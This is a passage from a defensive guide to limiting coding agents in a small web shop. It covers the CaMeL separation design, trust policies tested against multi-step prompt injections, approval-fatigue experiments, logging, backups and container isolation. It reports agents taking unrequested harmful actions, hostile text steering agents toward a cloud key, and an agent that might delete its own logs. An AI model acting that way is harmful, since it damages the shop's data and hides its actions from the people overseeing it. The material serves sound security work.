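All these checks apply to an action after the model has chosen it. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to keep other people's text from influencing the choice. It divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program with the necessary steps. The other reads outside text, but it has no tools and can only return values to the program. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks, before each tool call, whether the tool may receive the value.

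Suppose the developer asks which orders have a delivery note that names a particular day. The first model writes a program that fetches the notes, passes each one to the second model and saves the answers. A hostile note can produce a wrong answer for its own order, but it can't make the program look for the cloud key, because the program has no such step.

Debugging a failing test fits this design less well. The error message determines which file the agent should open next, and the message may come from a package that strangers wrote. To debug much at all, the agent must be able to change its plan after reading the message, which opens it to influence again. Repositories also contain commands that the agent should follow, such as installation instructions.

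Hegelich and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a test of three policies on 12 multi-step attacks and 12 harmless workflows. A policy that judged each step separately missed four attacks, because every step looked acceptable on its own. A policy that treated everything affected by outside text as equally untrusted refused 10 of the 12 harmless workflows. Their own policy, which has four levels of trust and marks sensitive data separately, stopped all 12 attacks and refused no harmless work. But with only 12 attacks tested, its true miss rate could still be above 20%.

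Jha and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that nobody had tested how well separation designs and runtime checks work in software repositories, and that researchers had evaluated separation mainly on general office-style tasks. Santos-Grueiro did run PORTICO on 14 tasks in eight real Python projects, but the agent broke no rule there even with full access, so the test couldn't show any protection. Until a vendor publishes results from repositories, including how many ordinary repairs the agent still completes, an analyst shouldn't rely on such a design to protect the shop.

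### What people catch when an agent asks

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The rate could be that high even if users read every prompt, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. In June 2026, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips approval or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. OpenAI also found that a sizeable minority of its own staff allowed every command that starts with `python`.

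An experiment measured fatigue more directly. Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent in a prepared environment. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

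The testers weren't working on their own code and risked nothing themselves, so a developer whose own database is at stake may well do better. Anthropic also published the study to support making auto mode the default. Even so, the drop within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue or habit. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, including all but six of the ones the testers refused. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so an inattentive person adds very little to an automatic check.

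Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. People chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, so the difference doesn't show that auto mode caused the lower rate. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems.

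People seem to pay more attention to some approval requests than to others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may give people more to disagree with, but a developer is still more likely to notice a bad idea in one plan than in the fortieth command they are asked to approve.

The shop should therefore reserve approval prompts for a few consequential actions, such as connecting to a live system, changing the build file or contacting a new domain. Each prompt should also include the facts the developer needs to decide. For example, "This command will connect to the production database, which holds 48,213 orders" might make them stop, while "Run the tests?" gives them no useful information. The harness should get the database's address and order count with a read-only query, because the model's own description may repeat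 its mistake.

Jha and colleagues point out that a command, or a file it uses, can change between approval and execution. The harness can prevent this by storing a hash of the approved script and refusing to run any other version. A team can test whether its members read approval prompts by repeating Anthropic's experiment. With everyone's prior agreement, it occasionally replaces a prompt with an obviously wrong request that does nothing if approved.

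### Keeping a useful record

A developer can use logs to notice a problem sooner and work out what to repair, though logs don't prevent damage. Codex can send a separate server a structured record that includes each tool decision, whether a person or a setting made it, and a snippet of the result. OpenAI leaves this export off by default. Even with it on, a snippet may omit an important line, so the shop should also keep the database's and the cloud provider's own logs. If the agent has its own login, the shop can see in those logs which changes the agent made.

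The log also needs protection, because it may contain source code, customers' addresses or a password that the agent printed. Codex hides the text of the user's prompts by default for this reason, but command output can also contain secrets.

A colleague who didn't see the session can test the log by trying to list every change the agent made from the log alone, then comparing the list with the actual state of the project and test database. The developer should also ask the agent to delete the log. If the agent succeeds, an attacker could hide the theft of the cloud key in the same way.

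### What the shop can undo

Version control works best for source files. OpenAI advises developers to start from a clean branch and commit often, so they can discard the agent's changes without losing their own. Files outside git need a separate copy. To test recovery, a developer can let an agent change a copy of the project, undo everything, and compare hashes of the whole folder from before and after, including files git ignores.

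A snapshot records a whole disk, virtual machine or database at one moment, so restoring it undoes even changes nobody thought to list, such as an edit to a startup file. This is nearly ideal for a container that holds only the agent's work, but restoring a live database would also discard every order customers had placed since the snapshot.

A log of changes can fill that gap. MySQL, the shop's database, can keep one, called the binary log. Suppose the last backup ran at 02:00, the agent emptied the orders table at 15:10 and someone noticed at 16:00. The developer restores the backup on a second server, replays the log up to just before 15:10, and copies the recovered orders into the live table. Orders placed after 15:10 stay where they are. If the agent used `TRUNCATE`, which empties a table and restarts its numbering, some new orders may have the same numbers as old ones, and a person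 has to resolve the conflicts. The backup and the log must be in an account that the agent's credentials can't reach, unlike the backups that Grigorev and Crane lost.

A transaction can prevent the loss, because its changes don't become final until the program commits them. A harness could run a deletion in a transaction, count the affected rows and cancel if there are more than ten. This works only within one database and only before the commit. Customers may have to wait while a person decides whether to commit, because the database locks the rows involved. MySQL commits `TRUNCATE` immediately, like the structural changes in the price migration, so nobody can cancel it.

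When a change is final, the shop may need a compensating action, which makes up for the first action without erasing it. A refund compensates for a mistaken charge, but the customer sees both on the bank statement and may go without the money for several days. Someone has to design a compensating action for each operation in advance, and that action can fail or run twice like any other.

None of these methods can recall an email that a customer has read. A second email can correct the first, though the customer may already have bought the mug elsewhere. If the shop holds outgoing email for ten minutes, the developer has that long to cancel it. If the cloud key leaks, the developer can replace it to stop further use, but can't take back what a thief has copied. No similar delay is available for the key, which is one more reason to keep it away from the agent.

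After an incident, the developer should go through these steps in order:

1. Stop the agent and any processes it left running.
2. Replace every credential the agent could read.
3. Copy the logs before anything overwrites them.
4. Restore the data on a separate system and check it.
5. Repair the live system and tell the customers affected.

Trofimov and Novikov estimate that about a quarter of agents' recoveries after partial failures did harm, so the same agent shouldn't carry out the recovery unsupervised. The only convincing test of these steps is to rehearse them on a copy and time them, because a backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete.

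### The web shop with these limits in place

To repair the failing test, the agent can work in a container on the laptop with a copy of the repository, an empty test database and the packages it needs. The other measures depend on that starting point:

| Measure | Setting for this repair | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove authority | No cloud key, production password or GitHub login | Damage to whatever the task does need |
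| Isolate | Writes only to the copy and the test database; no network beyond the model's own service | Bad code in the copy; flaws in the container software |
| Check actions | Refuse changes to the build file and the agent's own settings | Harmful changes in files the agent may edit |
| Ask a person | One review of the finished changes | Anything the reviewer misses |
| Record | Log on another machine, which the agent can't change | Damage before anyone reads the log |
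| Recover | Delete the container, or reverse the commit | Effects on customers after the shop publishes the code |

With this setup, the agent can't empty the orders table or steal the cloud key during the session unless it escapes from the container. In the earlier expected-loss example, which used invented figures, the average loss per session would fall from 1.19 hours to 0.2 if every harmful change took only an hour to repair.

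The most serious remaining risk is the code the agent writes, which the build server or the live website will later run with real credentials. The container can't detect a line that deletes orders or adds a secret discount code, so the shop relies on its tests and a human reviewer. The reviewer should check changes to tests and database commands first, and the build server should not have the production password when it runs unreviewed changes.

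Isolation doesn't change what the harness sends, so the shop's source code still goes to the company that runs the model. The developer may also turn the limits off on a busy day. The analyst can reduce that temptation by making the restricted container quicker to start than an agent with full access.

Moving the prices from euros to cents carries more risk because it requires changing the live database. The agent can write the migration in the container and test it on a copy of the database with customers' personal details removed. The developer then pauses the website, makes a backup and runs the reviewed script with a temporary login that can change only what the migration needs. The agent doesn't need access to the live database. If the script stops halfway, the developer can restore the backup before reopening the website, and the shop loses an hour of sales.
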